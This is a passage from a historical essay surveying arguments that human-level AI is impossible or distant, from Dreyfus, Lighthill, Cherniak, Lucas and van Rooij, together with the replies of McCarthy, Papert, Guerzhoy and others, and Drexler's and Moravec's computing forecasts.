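The rule isn't about birthdays, toys or gifts in particular, so it is unclear which frame it belongs in. It is also false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies. A programmer can list these as exceptions, but that starts a regress, because the exceptions have exceptions too. Some children have too many marbles, and one giant cookie may be enough, unless the child always wants more. To tell which exception applies, the program has to know why people want kites, money and cookies, which is the understanding the rule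 was supposed to provide.

The example is good evidence that no list of rules will ever be complete. It is weaker evidence that a program must fail, because each new layer of exceptions covers rarer cases than the one before. A program with the first rule and a few exceptions could interpret this story and many others like it correctly. Its general performance depends on how quickly the exceptions become rarer, which nobody can discover by inventing more of them.

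### Cyc

Some researchers concluded that programs simply needed much more knowledge. Goldstein and Papert, in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, argued that intelligence rests on large amounts of diverse knowledge rather than a few general principles. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to supply that knowledge, at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an American industry consortium. Its staff used a logical language to write down facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them, such as that dead people do not go shopping.

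In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He hoped it would then know enough to learn the rest by reading. By 2017 it contained about 24.5 million rules and assertions, and the work had taken well over 1,000 person-years. It had some commercial uses but never showed the general common sense Lenat was aiming for, and people went on entering knowledge by hand.

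The staff also had to divide the knowledge into thousands of separate contexts, because many statements are true only in some settings. For example, there are no vampires in everyday life, but Dracula is one in Bram Stoker's novel. The program has to choose the right context before it can use the knowledge, which is the difficulty Dreyfus had described in 1965.

Notes from one of his classes, *Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998), trace a line from Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, through Minsky's frames to Cyc. Husserl spent twenty-five years trying to spell out everything people take for granted in perceiving ordinary objects, and ended up calling this an "infinite task". In a draft of *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, the Dreyfus brothers mention Cyc alongside the question "Can you whistle and eat at the same time?" Most people have never learned the answer as a fact and instead imagine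 trying it.

Cyc is the strongest evidence for the practical side of the argument. Lenat's estimate was far too low, even allowing for the simple assertions that the later figure counts along with rules. The project does not prove the task impossible, since a different notation or much more money might have produced a better result, and Lenat never accepted that the approach had failed.

### From novice to expert

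Expert systems were also microworlds, but useful ones. The brothers agreed that both MYCIN and DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements, performed impressively. They thought both succeeded because their subjects have little to do with everyday common sense. Even in these subjects, the builders had trouble obtaining rules. Edward Feigenbaum, who developed DENDRAL, found that when he stated the rule an expert seemed to be using, the expert would agree and then explain that anyone who had seen enough cases knew it wasn't true. At that point, Feigenbaum wrote, knowledge "threatens to become ten thousand special cases".

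Feigenbaum believed that experts still follow rules but no longer notice them, just as adults no longer think about the steps in tying their shoes. Dreyfus and Dreyfus proposed that learning runs the other way, from rules to particular cases. They developed this account for the US Air Force, after interviewing fighter pilots and studying data on chess players, and published it in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, restates it with these examples:

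| Stage | Driver | Chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Changes to second gear at ten miles an hour | Adds up the value of the pieces and makes every exchange that shows a profit |
| Advanced beginner | Changes gear when the engine sounds as if it is racing or straining | Recognizes a weakened king's side and follows the advice to attack it |
| Competent | Leaving a freeway, attends to speed and ignores the gears, then works out whether to brake | Chooses to attack the king and accepts losses elsewhere on the board |
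| Proficient | Feels that the car is going too fast on a wet curve, then decides how to slow down | Sees at once that it is time to attack, then calculates how |
| Expert | Slows down by the right amount without deliberating | Sees the best move |

The important change comes at the competent stage, when learners notice more than they can handle and must choose a plan for what to ignore. Nobody can give them rules for this, because there are more kinds of situation than anyone can name. They feel responsible for the choice, and the brothers thought that the resulting elation or remorse gradually strengthens good responses until learners no longer use the rules. If a programmer then presses an expert for rules, the expert will fall back on those that beginners learn, and the program will perform only as well as those rules allow.

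The brothers asked Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, to play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games. This suggests that strong chess doesn't depend on conscious analysis, but it doesn't show what the brain does instead. Dreyfus cites an estimate that an expert distinguishes roughly 100,000 types of position. Simon had also credited grandmasters with a large store of patterns, but he treated the patterns as rules. The two sides disagreed about whether anyone could define the patterns in terms that a program could check.

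The psychologist Fernand Gobet later objected that the model conflicts with the evidence and with common sense. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) called his account of the model a caricature. They pointed out that *Mind over Machine* has a section on experts who deliberate because they are unsure what to do.

Even if the model describes people correctly, a program may match human experts by other means. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, the brothers wrote that the rule-based approach could not even produce expert systems "as good as experts". Their favourite example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which after 35 years of work could beat any amateur but was not a champion. Yet Deep Blue, the computer that defeated the world chess champion in 1997, used largely hand-written rules to judge positions and examined about 200 million positions a second. No human plays that way. Chess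 is a closed domain with exact rules, so Deep Blue's victory is evidence against the brothers' claim about expertise but not against their claim about everyday understanding.

### A degenerating research programme

Dreyfus and Dreyfus called symbolic AI a perfect example of a degenerating research programme. The term comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. He considered a programme progressive while its theories successfully predicted new facts, and degenerating when its supporters mostly adjusted their theories to fit facts that others had found. The brothers used a simpler version, in which a degenerating programme begins with a success in a new domain, runs into unexpected problems it cannot solve, and ends when its practitioners give it up.

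The Dreyfus brothers divided the history of symbolic AI into three periods of about ten years. In the first, from 1955, Newell and Simon concentrated on search. Their General Problem Solver repeatedly chose an operation that would reduce the difference between the current situation and the goal. In the second, from 1965, researchers worked on microworlds. In both periods they tried to use as little knowledge as possible. From about 1975 they had to face the problem of common sense directly, and the brothers thought this problem had blocked all theoretical progress since. Minsky had once hoped that a few hundred thousand facts would be enough, but by 1982 he was telling a reporter that AI was one of the hardest problems scientists had ever taken on.

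In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) accepted this history as roughly correct but incomplete. In 1958 he had proposed giving programs common sense. This looked difficult to him even then, so he had always thought AI was likely to be a hard scientific problem. For McCarthy, at least, the trouble of the 1970s was not the unexpected setback that the brothers' definition requires.

Lakatos also allowed that a degenerating programme can recover, and the Dreyfus brothers' own essay describes a case. By 1970 almost everyone in AI thought neural networks were dead, but by 1988 frustrated researchers were flocking to them. The label "degenerating" fairly described symbolic AI in the 1980s, but such labels are a poor guide to how an approach will be doing a few decades later.

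Hilary Putnam, a Harvard philosopher who had once championed comparing minds to computer programs, was equally unimpressed by AI's progress. His essay in the same issue of Daedalus, *Much Ado About Not Very Much*, considers how a machine could learn from experience. Suppose that nobody who has entered Emerson Hall at Harvard has ever been able to speak Inuit. A machine using a simple rule of generalization would predict that an Inuit speaker who walks in will lose the language. People know that entering a building doesn't make anyone forget a language. A machine would need to know this too, and to recognize that it is relevant here, before it could generalize sensibly.

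Putnam suspected that no master program lies behind human intelligence. Evolution may have worked like a tinkerer and accumulated an enormous number of separate tricks, which AI researchers would then have to discover one by one. He asked why anyone should devote a journal issue to AI before the field had achieved something.

Daniel Dennett's answer, *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, appeared alongside Putnam's essay. Dennett thought AI had already helped philosophers, because a program runs only if its author has supplied every step, and philosophers had habitually left out the hard ones. He did not claim that AI had solved any of the old riddles about the mind, and his defense of the research gives no reason to think success was near. Putnam's idea is more relevant to when human-level AI might arrive. If researchers must find a huge number of tricks by hand, it is far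 off, but this would not follow if a machine could acquire the tricks by itself.

### A limit on one method

If the Dreyfus brothers' argument is sound, nobody can give a machine everyday understanding by writing it down as facts and rules. Hubert Dreyfus at first drew a wider conclusion, writing in 1965 that significant progress on everyday tasks would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing example. This claim is broader than Muehlhauser's reading, which is that Dreyfus meant only computers running symbolic programs.

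But the same paper undermines the wider conclusion. Dreyfus conceded there that a digital computer can in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including the brain. He set this aside because nobody knew the equations and the calculation would take too long, but both of those limits can change as knowledge and computing power do.

Dreyfus's later statements were more careful. He wrote that conversing with computers in ordinary language was "not in principle impossible", though he doubted that current techniques would ever achieve it. By 1988 he and his brother regarded neural networks, which researchers simulated on ordinary digital computers, as a serious alternative. Over twenty years, his objection had shifted from the digital computer itself to the way it was programmed.

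Papert had already explained how a program can exist even when people can't state its rules. He imagined a sealed computer that sorts blocks into two stacks while observers try to state its criterion in terms of edges and corners. They would find rough descriptions but might never get it exactly right, and could wrongly conclude that no program could do what the machine did. The program is fully explicit, but its instructions refer to the machine's internal operations, not to features that people would name. Similarly, people's inability to say how they understand the story about Jack's kite shows that programmers can't get a program that understands it by asking people for their rules, but it doesn't show that no such program could exist.

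Rosenblatt had drawn the practical conclusion in 1962, in a passage that Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote. He thought that researchers could sometimes find out what kind of system can develop an ability without working out what logical structure the ability requires. If he was right, the failure to formalise common sense would delay human-level AI only until someone built a system that could develop it. The brothers also doubted that neural networks would succeed soon, but they needed separate arguments for that.

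## Is there a mathematical reason to think intelligence is out of reach?

The Dreyfus brothers relied mainly on symbolic AI's record of failure. A mathematical proof could also rule out methods that nobody has tried yet. Critics have offered mathematical arguments since the 1960s. Most start from a sound theorem or calculation, and the dispute is over whether the conclusion about intelligence follows from it.

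### Combinatorial explosion

In 1972 James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, spent two months surveying the field for Britain's Science Research Council. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) combined his survey with comments from several specialists, and the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

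Lighthill singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, the failure to recognize the implications of the combinatorial explosion. He thought it would overwhelm any general-purpose program that had to combine items from a large store of knowledge. He also blamed it for machines' inability to learn more than tiny spoken vocabularies, such as the ten digits, and for how little theorem-proving programs gained from faster computers. He expected it to prevent anyone from extending SHRDLU far beyond its world of blocks. Some scientists had written to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill reported the opposite view, which proved correct, that it was unrealistic to expect a general system that could learn and handle a large knowledge base before the end of the twentieth century.

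The growth in combinations is a mathematical fact, but whether it stops a program depends on how the program searches. Suppose each player in a game always has 30 legal moves, and a program looks ten moves ahead, counting both players' moves. If it examines every line of play, it must judge 30^10 final positions, or about 5.9 × 10^14. At a million positions a second, this takes about 19 years.

A method called alpha-beta search gets the same answer with much less work. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees it a draw and is checking a second. If the first reply it examines wins for the opponent, it can reject the second move without examining the other 29 replies. The program skips the most positions when it tries the best moves first. Showing that the first player can get at least a certain result then requires one good move at each of that player's five turns and all 30 replies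 at each of the opponent's, or 30^5 positions. Showing that the first player can do no better requires all 30 moves at each of that player's turns and one good reply at each of the opponent's, which adds another 30^5. The two sets share one position, so the total is 2 × 30^5 − 1, or about 4.9 × 10^7, which the same computer can search in 49 seconds.

In *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1987), John McCarthy recalled finding an early form of alpha-beta search in 1956. The Soviet mathematician Alexander Brudno published the method in 1963, ten years before Lighthill's survey. No program can order its moves perfectly, since that would require knowing the answer in advance, but rules of thumb help, such as first trying moves that have worked in similar positions. Even with ideal ordering, the explosion returns at greater depths, and looking twenty moves ahead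 would take the same computer about 37 years. Alpha-beta search roughly doubles how far a program can look, which may be enough, since the program only has to play better than its opponents.

Lighthill knew that rules of thumb, or heuristics, could narrow a search, but he objected that people had to supply them. In a chess program, he wrote, "The intelligence contribution is human", and the computer added only speed and reliability. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied in the same volume that learning how to express such knowledge was one of the aims of the research. He agreed that nobody knew how to make a program develop its own heuristics, but said there could be no guarantee of success and no proof that it was impossible. He thought Lighthill's doubts about large knowledge bases were "almost an act of faith".

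McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, his answer to Lighthill, points out that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that what they normally called a heuristic was a device for reducing it. He was less confident about chess. He expected master-level play to require programs that could recognize patterns of play, and saw no way to predict when that would happen. By 1987 the program Hitech had a strong master rating. McCarthy noted that it used a lot of chess lore, but also more brute force than he considered "genuinely necessary".

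### Too slow or too limited?

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician at New York University, raised the issue again in a 1986 technical report, *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence*. As McCarthy understood him, Schwartz presumed that the combinatorial explosion was the main limit on AI programs. He wanted researchers to pick out sharply defined problems from AI's confused goals and solve them exactly. The ideal would be something like the solution to nim, a game in which players take objects from heaps and a short calculation gives a winning move whenever there is one.

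McCarthy thought that too few mechanisms of intelligence corresponded to problems that mathematicians could solve. Even alpha-beta search had not come from a conventional mathematical discovery. The computer scientist Donald Knuth later analysed it in detail, but assumed that the program tried moves in random order. McCarthy called the analysis "almost entirely beside the point", because the method is valuable when a program tries good moves first. He presumed that Knuth had chosen random order because it made the mathematics manageable.

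Their larger disagreement was about what held programs back. McCarthy wrote in a letter to Schwartz that the programs were "too limited", and that slowness was not the problem. Their small set of functions and predicates (the terms in which a program can state facts) was too narrow to express common sense. McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a medical expert system that Schwartz had criticized. On a faster computer, MYCIN would give the same advice sooner. If McCarthy was right, AI lacked ideas, and the mathematics of search can't be used to estimate how long people will take to find them.

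### The size of the mind's program

Christopher Cherniak, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, asked how long a program would have to be to capture a whole human mind. Cherniak's *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988) gives this rough inventory:

| Contents of the mind | Number of items |
|---|---|
| Words and concepts | 100,000 |
| Facts and common sense | 100,000 |
| Memories of events | 2,000,000 |
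| Goals | 100,000 |
| Visual patterns | 200,000 |
| Patterns from the other senses | 200,000 |
| Motor skills | 200,000 |

Cherniak based the largest figure on the assumption that people form one lasting memory a minute, or about 36 million in a 70-year life. He subtracted a third for dreamless sleep and assumed that people forget nine-tenths of the rest, which leaves a little over two million. The visual figure allows for someone who reads 50,000 Chinese characters and plays expert chess.

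The total is about three million items, and Cherniak allowed for up to ten million. To check that a brain could hold this many, he assumed the cortex has 10 billion neurons with 5,000 connections each. If a fifth of the connections store knowledge, each of ten million items gets a million connections. At one bit per connection, each item has room for about 60 pages of text. The items could therefore fit, although the estimate depends on where one item stops and the next begins, which Cherniak called a "conceptual morass".

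If each item took 100 lines of code, ten million items would take a billion lines. President Reagan's missile shield, whose software Parnas thought nobody could ever trust, was expected to need about ten million lines. Cherniak cited studies that found around one error per 100 statements even in properly tested software. Formal proofs of correctness were no help at this scale. Programmers had managed them only for programs a page or two long, and a proof for a huge program would be so long that it would probably contain errors.

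Cherniak argued that size was only part of the trouble, because a mind must also take shortcuts. To check whether 138 unrelated beliefs are consistent by trying every combination of true and false, an ideal computer would need more time than has passed since the big bang, even if it checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. People must therefore use what he called "quick-and-dirty" procedures, which are fast but sometimes wrong. A program that works this way makes some mistakes by design, so a tester has to decide how many are acceptable and in which situations. That depends on human purposes that nobody has managed to define exactly.

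Cherniak concluded that people could never establish that a program correctly and completely modelled the mind. He said this did not prove that nobody could construct one. Nature might already have done so, and a simpler program with a different structure might produce the full range of human-level behaviour. He also noted that the genetic instructions for building a brain take up at most about 30,000 pages, far less than the program he imagined. If a short description can produce a large mind, engineers might not have to write out the mind's contents.

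His argument is therefore about whether people could understand and trust such a machine. He wondered whether anyone could rationally rely on it as much as on a human taxi driver, and thought it might have to remain a laboratory curiosity. In a footnote he mentioned a story of his in which engineers had more and more practical success with AI while understanding less and less of how it worked.

### Gödel's theorem

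In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms with rules for deriving theorems. His proof applies to any such system that includes basic arithmetic, is consistent (never yields a contradiction), and has rules that a machine could apply. For each of these systems, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "this system contains no proof of G". If the system could prove G, it could also prove that this proof existed, which would contradict G. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G, so G is true.

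Mortimer Taube, an information scientist, used the theorem against AI in *Computers and Common Sense* (1961). The philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known version of the argument the same year. Lucas reasoned that a computer with a fixed program can produce only the theorems of some formal system. He could see that the system's G was true, but the computer could not prove it, so he concluded that no computer could be equivalent to his mind. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and proposed that human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate.

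The standard reply is that Gödel proved only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a computer can prove that too. To assert G itself, Lucas would have to know that the system was consistent, and he couldn't know this about a program complicated enough to match a human mathematician. If brains work by computable processes, the theorem limits them too, and there is a G for Lucas that he cannot prove. Penrose denied that brains are computable, but the argument was supposed to establish this, and he had no independent physical evidence for it.

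The theorem also applies only to consistent systems, while people make mistakes and correct them. Alan Turing pointed out in 1947 that such theorems don't limit how intelligent a machine can be if it is allowed to make mistakes.

Cherniak drew the opposite lesson from a related result. In 1936 Alonzo Church proved that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence of formal logic, whether it follows from given premises. The usual philosophical model of a rational person required this ability. Cherniak concluded that the model was wrong about people, rather than that people can do something no computer can.

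Even if Lucas were right, it would matter little for human-level AI, because a computer that cannot prove one specially constructed sentence about its own program might still do everything people are paid to do.

### A theorem about learning

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues granted that human thought is a form of computation, so a program with human-like behaviour exists. But they claimed to prove mathematically that nobody can use machine learning to find such a program from examples in a realistic amount of time.

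They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method that anyone will ever invent. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n binary digits, with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. The examples come from a probability distribution D. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, a smaller set B_s is human-like in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, short enough to fit in the available memory, for which

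Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability of choosing a human-like behaviour at random. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice is right 5% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. The margin ε(n) may be tiny, provided it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Ingenia may also fail on most attempts.

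Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. The proof that Ingenia's problem is intractable uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable in 2022. Someone receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers. They also receive a promise that either some short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. They must find out which is the case. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, they could do so as follows:

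1. Run the method on the examples to get a program.
2. Test the program on new examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. If it clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

A fast learning method would make it possible to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so no such method can exist. Like other results of this type, this conclusion depends on an assumption that nearly all computer scientists accept but nobody has proved. The assumption is roughly that some problems have no fast solution even though their answers are easy to check.

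Van Rooij and colleagues inferred that any AI built within "the next few decades or so" would at best be a "decoy" that, however impressive it looked, would behave unlike a person in exponentially many situations. They drew the same conclusion about single abilities, such as language and perception. They also rejected the idea of building a mind piece by piece, because engineers who could make the pieces and fit them together quickly would have a fast solution to the whole problem.

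*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. In the description of Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof, D can be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw samples. This includes examples that nobody could learn from, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random. A method that works on human behaviour might fail on these, and then it couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

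If the proof worked for human behaviour, it would work for anything else that machines learn from examples. Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics is unchanged, so learning to label the photographs should also be intractable, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The same argument would also imply that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

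The gap is between worst-case and typical-case hardness. A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast method fails on some instances, but those may not be the instances anyone cares about. For example, it is hard in the worst case to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. But if each condition mentions at most two statements, a fast method always works. Cherniak cited a similar result about the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best way to allocate resources. The mathematician Steve Smale had proved that the instances on which the algorithm is slow are, in a certain sense, rare.

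To repair the proof, someone would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy saw several barriers to this. Nobody has a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and what researchers do know suggests it is highly structured. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Learning systems also have built-in biases towards certain patterns, and the right bias can make a difficult problem easy. The network that learned ImageNet, for example, had a design well suited to images.

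One could repair the argument by claiming that people can carry out any algorithm, including those whose results no machine could learn to predict. Guerzhoy doubted that people can do this in their heads. If they use pencil and paper, the data could include their intermediate steps, which might make learning easier. He did not prove that human behaviour is learnable, and he accepted that a suitable bias might never be found.

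Even if the proof were repaired, it would not by itself show how many years it will take to build AI that can handle situations as complex as those people face. Intractability describes how the work grows as situations become more complex without limit.

### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make the strongest claim, that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, with or without computers. They also argue that people act in open-ended environments that are "non-ergodic", meaning roughly that even a very long record of the past may not be representative of the future.

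Opponents of Landgrebe and Smith often cite theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. They also appeal to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, according to which a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reject this second argument. They also dismiss rising test scores as the result of flawed tests and training data that contained the answers.

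The approximation theorems establish only that a suitable network exists, not that anyone could find it by training. But refuting an argument that AI is possible does not prove that AI is impossible. Papert's reply to Dreyfus about betting on horses applies here too, since people also misjudge unpredictable environments. Human-level AI also would not have to predict what any particular person will do. Deep Blue beat a world chess champion even though no model can predict exactly which moves a champion will choose.

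## How did the early transhumanists answer?

Drexler thought engineers who didn't know how to program intelligence could copy the brain instead. Moravec thought AI researchers had been using computers millions of times too weak, and that the falling price of computing made it possible to predict roughly when this would change.

### Drexler on thinking machines

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mostly about nanotechnology, especially "assemblers", molecular machines that would build things atom by atom. He devoted the fifth chapter to AI because he expected machines that could do engineering to speed up every other technology.

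Many people found the idea of an intelligent machine absurd because the machines they knew were stupid. Drexler answered that the stupidity of today's machines proves nothing about later ones. He blamed some of the resistance on "biochauvinism", the prejudice that living things will always have a monopoly on intelligence. His answer rebuts a weak argument, but not the stronger one made by Hubert Dreyfus, who had explained why a particular way of programming machines kept failing.

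Other critics doubted that people were clever enough to program intelligence. Drexler thought this amounted to saying that because the critic couldn't see how to do it, nobody ever would. He was right that this doesn't follow, but people who can't see how to do something also have no grounds for expecting it soon.

Drexler also distinguished "technical AI", which would deal with the physical world and design things, from "social AI", which would deal with people and might pass for human in conversation. He expected automated engineering to be the easier of the two, since an engineering program doesn't need to imitate human knowledge and failings. Computer-aided design programs already existed, and EURISKO, a program that could revise its own rules of thumb, impressed him. But programs that could hold a conversation arrived before programs that could do an engineer's job.

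Drexler then conceded that programming a machine to match human abilities would take new science, which placed it "beyond firm projection". By contrast, he wrote, thoughtful engineers could be confident decades before Sputnik that rockets would reach the Moon, because they already had the necessary science. His position on programmed AI was therefore close to that of McCarthy, who gave a range of five to 500 years.

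Marvin Minsky gave a more general reason for caution in his foreword to the book, which Drexler (2006) reprinted in *Engines of Creation 2.0*. He argued that anyone who could see the details of a technology fifty years ahead could probably build it much sooner.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Drexler's way round the missing science was to copy the brain's structure:

1. Neurobiologists find out how individual neurons work.
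2. Molecular machines the size of viruses map a brain, cell by cell and, where necessary, molecule by molecule.
3. Engineers build electronic devices that respond to signals as neurons do, only faster.
4. They connect these devices in the pattern they found in the brain.

If every part and connection is right, the whole will think, even if nobody can explain how. Drexler pointed out that a photocopier reproduces a page without reading it.

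I. J. Good had made the same suggestion in 1959, but Drexler gave it a more definite form. The suggestion answers the critics' claim that people must formalise intelligence before they can build it, though copying a brain still requires knowledge. The designers of photocopiers knew that only the marks on the paper mattered. Someone who copies a brain has to know which features of a neuron matter, and needs instruments that can record them. Drexler relied on molecular machines that nobody could build in 1986, so his proposal was no basis for a date either.

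Drexler did estimate how fast such a machine would be. Signals travel along nerves at less than 100 metres per second, and electronic signals are about a million times faster. At that ratio, the machine would do ten million seconds of human thinking, or about 2,800 hours, in ten seconds. An engineer working eight hours a day would need 347 days to do the same, so Drexler's comparison with a year's work is correct. In an hour, the machine would do more than three centuries of such work. This calculation covers only thinking, however, and the machine would still have to wait for slow experiments.

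### Moravec's first estimates

Moravec came to the subject through his work on stereoscopic vision for robots as a student of McCarthy's in the early 1970s. The laboratory's computer ran at just under one MIPS (a million instructions per second), which was far too slow even for this one task. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

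Moravec compared the switching operations in a brain with those in a computer, and concluded by 1974 that matching the brain would take about a trillion operations per second. Transistors were becoming a hundred times cheaper every decade. Intel had begun to put a whole computer on one chip, and a million such chips might be enough to match the brain. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a 1978 essay, he wrote that engineers could close the millionfold gap in ten years. No one offered the billions of dollars this would have cost, and in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* he called the proposal implausible.

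His forecasts changed as follows:

| Forecast made in | Operations per second to match a brain | Machine | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about 10 years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer | In about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A 10-million-dollar supercomputer | Before 2010 |
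| 1988 | 10 trillion | A 1,000-dollar personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A 1,000-dollar personal computer | In the 2020s |

The early dates depended on someone paying for a crash programme. From 1988, Moravec assumed only that computers would keep getting cheaper, and his predicted date hardly changed after that.

### From the retina to the brain

*Mind Children* (1988) contains the best-known version of the calculation. Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it better than any other large circuit in the nervous system, and because robot vision programs did some of the same work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the arithmetic in detail. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The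 retina processes about ten images per second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

Moravec scaled this up to the whole brain. In 1988 he multiplied by 10,000 and got 10 trillion. He later recalled that he had used the number of neurons, but his 1998 figures, 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, give a ratio of only 1,000. By volume, the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. The 1988 multiplier is midway between these two ratios on a logarithmic scale. In 1998 he switched to volume, reasoning that brain neurons tend to be larger than retinal ones, and his estimate rose to 100 trillion, or 100 million MIPS.

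The last step was to project the price of computing. Moravec had collected prices going back to 1900 and found that a given sum bought a million times more computing in 1980 than in 1940. Computers doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months by the 1980s, and every 12 months by the late 1990s.

Moravec's date depends more on how fast computing power grows than on how much computing the brain does. In 1998 an AI program typically had about 500 MIPS of computing power. Reaching 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the brain, takes between 17 and 18 doublings, which would happen by 2016 at the fastest of his three rates and by 2033 at the slowest. If the brain does ten times more computing than he thought, the date is only three to seven years later. That is why he could raise his estimate tenfold in 1998 without changing the date.

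Moravec's weakest step is extrapolating from the retina to the rest of the brain. He could compare the retina with working programs, but for nearly all of the rest he had no such program and had to assume that someone would eventually write one that was equally efficient.

Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so it would have had to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent reason for choosing a thirtieth. The computing power needed to play at a given level also depends on the program. In a comment on a 2021 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky,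 the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. If Moravec had used a better program for the comparison, he would have had to conclude that the brain was less powerful or that Kasparov applied a smaller fraction of it to chess.

### Why AI had failed for thirty years

Moravec's 1998 paper also answers the critics who took symbolic AI's record as evidence that the approach could not work. He wrote that computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but those that AI researchers used stayed at about one MIPS. In the 1950s, the few AI centres had some of the largest computers in existence. As funding tightened and research groups multiplied, they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Moravec equated one MIPS with about a thousand neurons,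 fewer than an insect has.

If he was right, researchers had spent thirty years trying to produce intelligence on a hundred-millionth of the necessary hardware. They would have failed whatever method they used, so their failure is weak evidence about how long success would take on adequate machines.

He supported this by pointing to AI's progress after 1990, when the computing power available to AI programs began to double every year. Programs that read printed text appeared when ordinary computers reached about 10 MIPS. At first people designed most of the rules these programs used to recognize letters, but above 100 MIPS programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Speech recognition developed in a similar way. Sphinx II, which Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of volunteers' recorded speech.

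These are good examples, but they come from perception, and the programs that learned benefited most. Cyc is a counterexample, since its staff kept entering knowledge by hand while their computers became vastly faster. More computing power helped some methods much more than others, and Moravec's curve could not show which method would turn that power into general intelligence.

### What the hardware did

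The supercomputer forecast came true early. By the early 2000s several machines could do more than 10 trillion operations per second. In 2004 Virginia Tech reached that speed with 1,100 linked Macintosh computers for about six million dollars.

The forecast for personal computers also held up. Beren Millidge's *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* (2025) uses the example of a 2022 graphics card that does about 80 trillion operations per second and cost 2,000 to 4,000 dollars. That is 20 to 40 trillion operations per second for every 1,000 dollars, which is more than Moravec's 1988 figure and less than his 1998 figure. The comparison somewhat overstates the card's performance, because these are low-precision operations. Memory fell further behind, since the card holds 24 gigabytes and Moravec's 1988 figure was 100 terabits, or 12.5 terabytes.

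The first machines that were fast enough for intelligence were not intelligent. In 2006 Drexler noted that computers had become 10,000 times more powerful in the twenty years since his book, while revolutionary advances in machine intelligence "continued to await new ideas".

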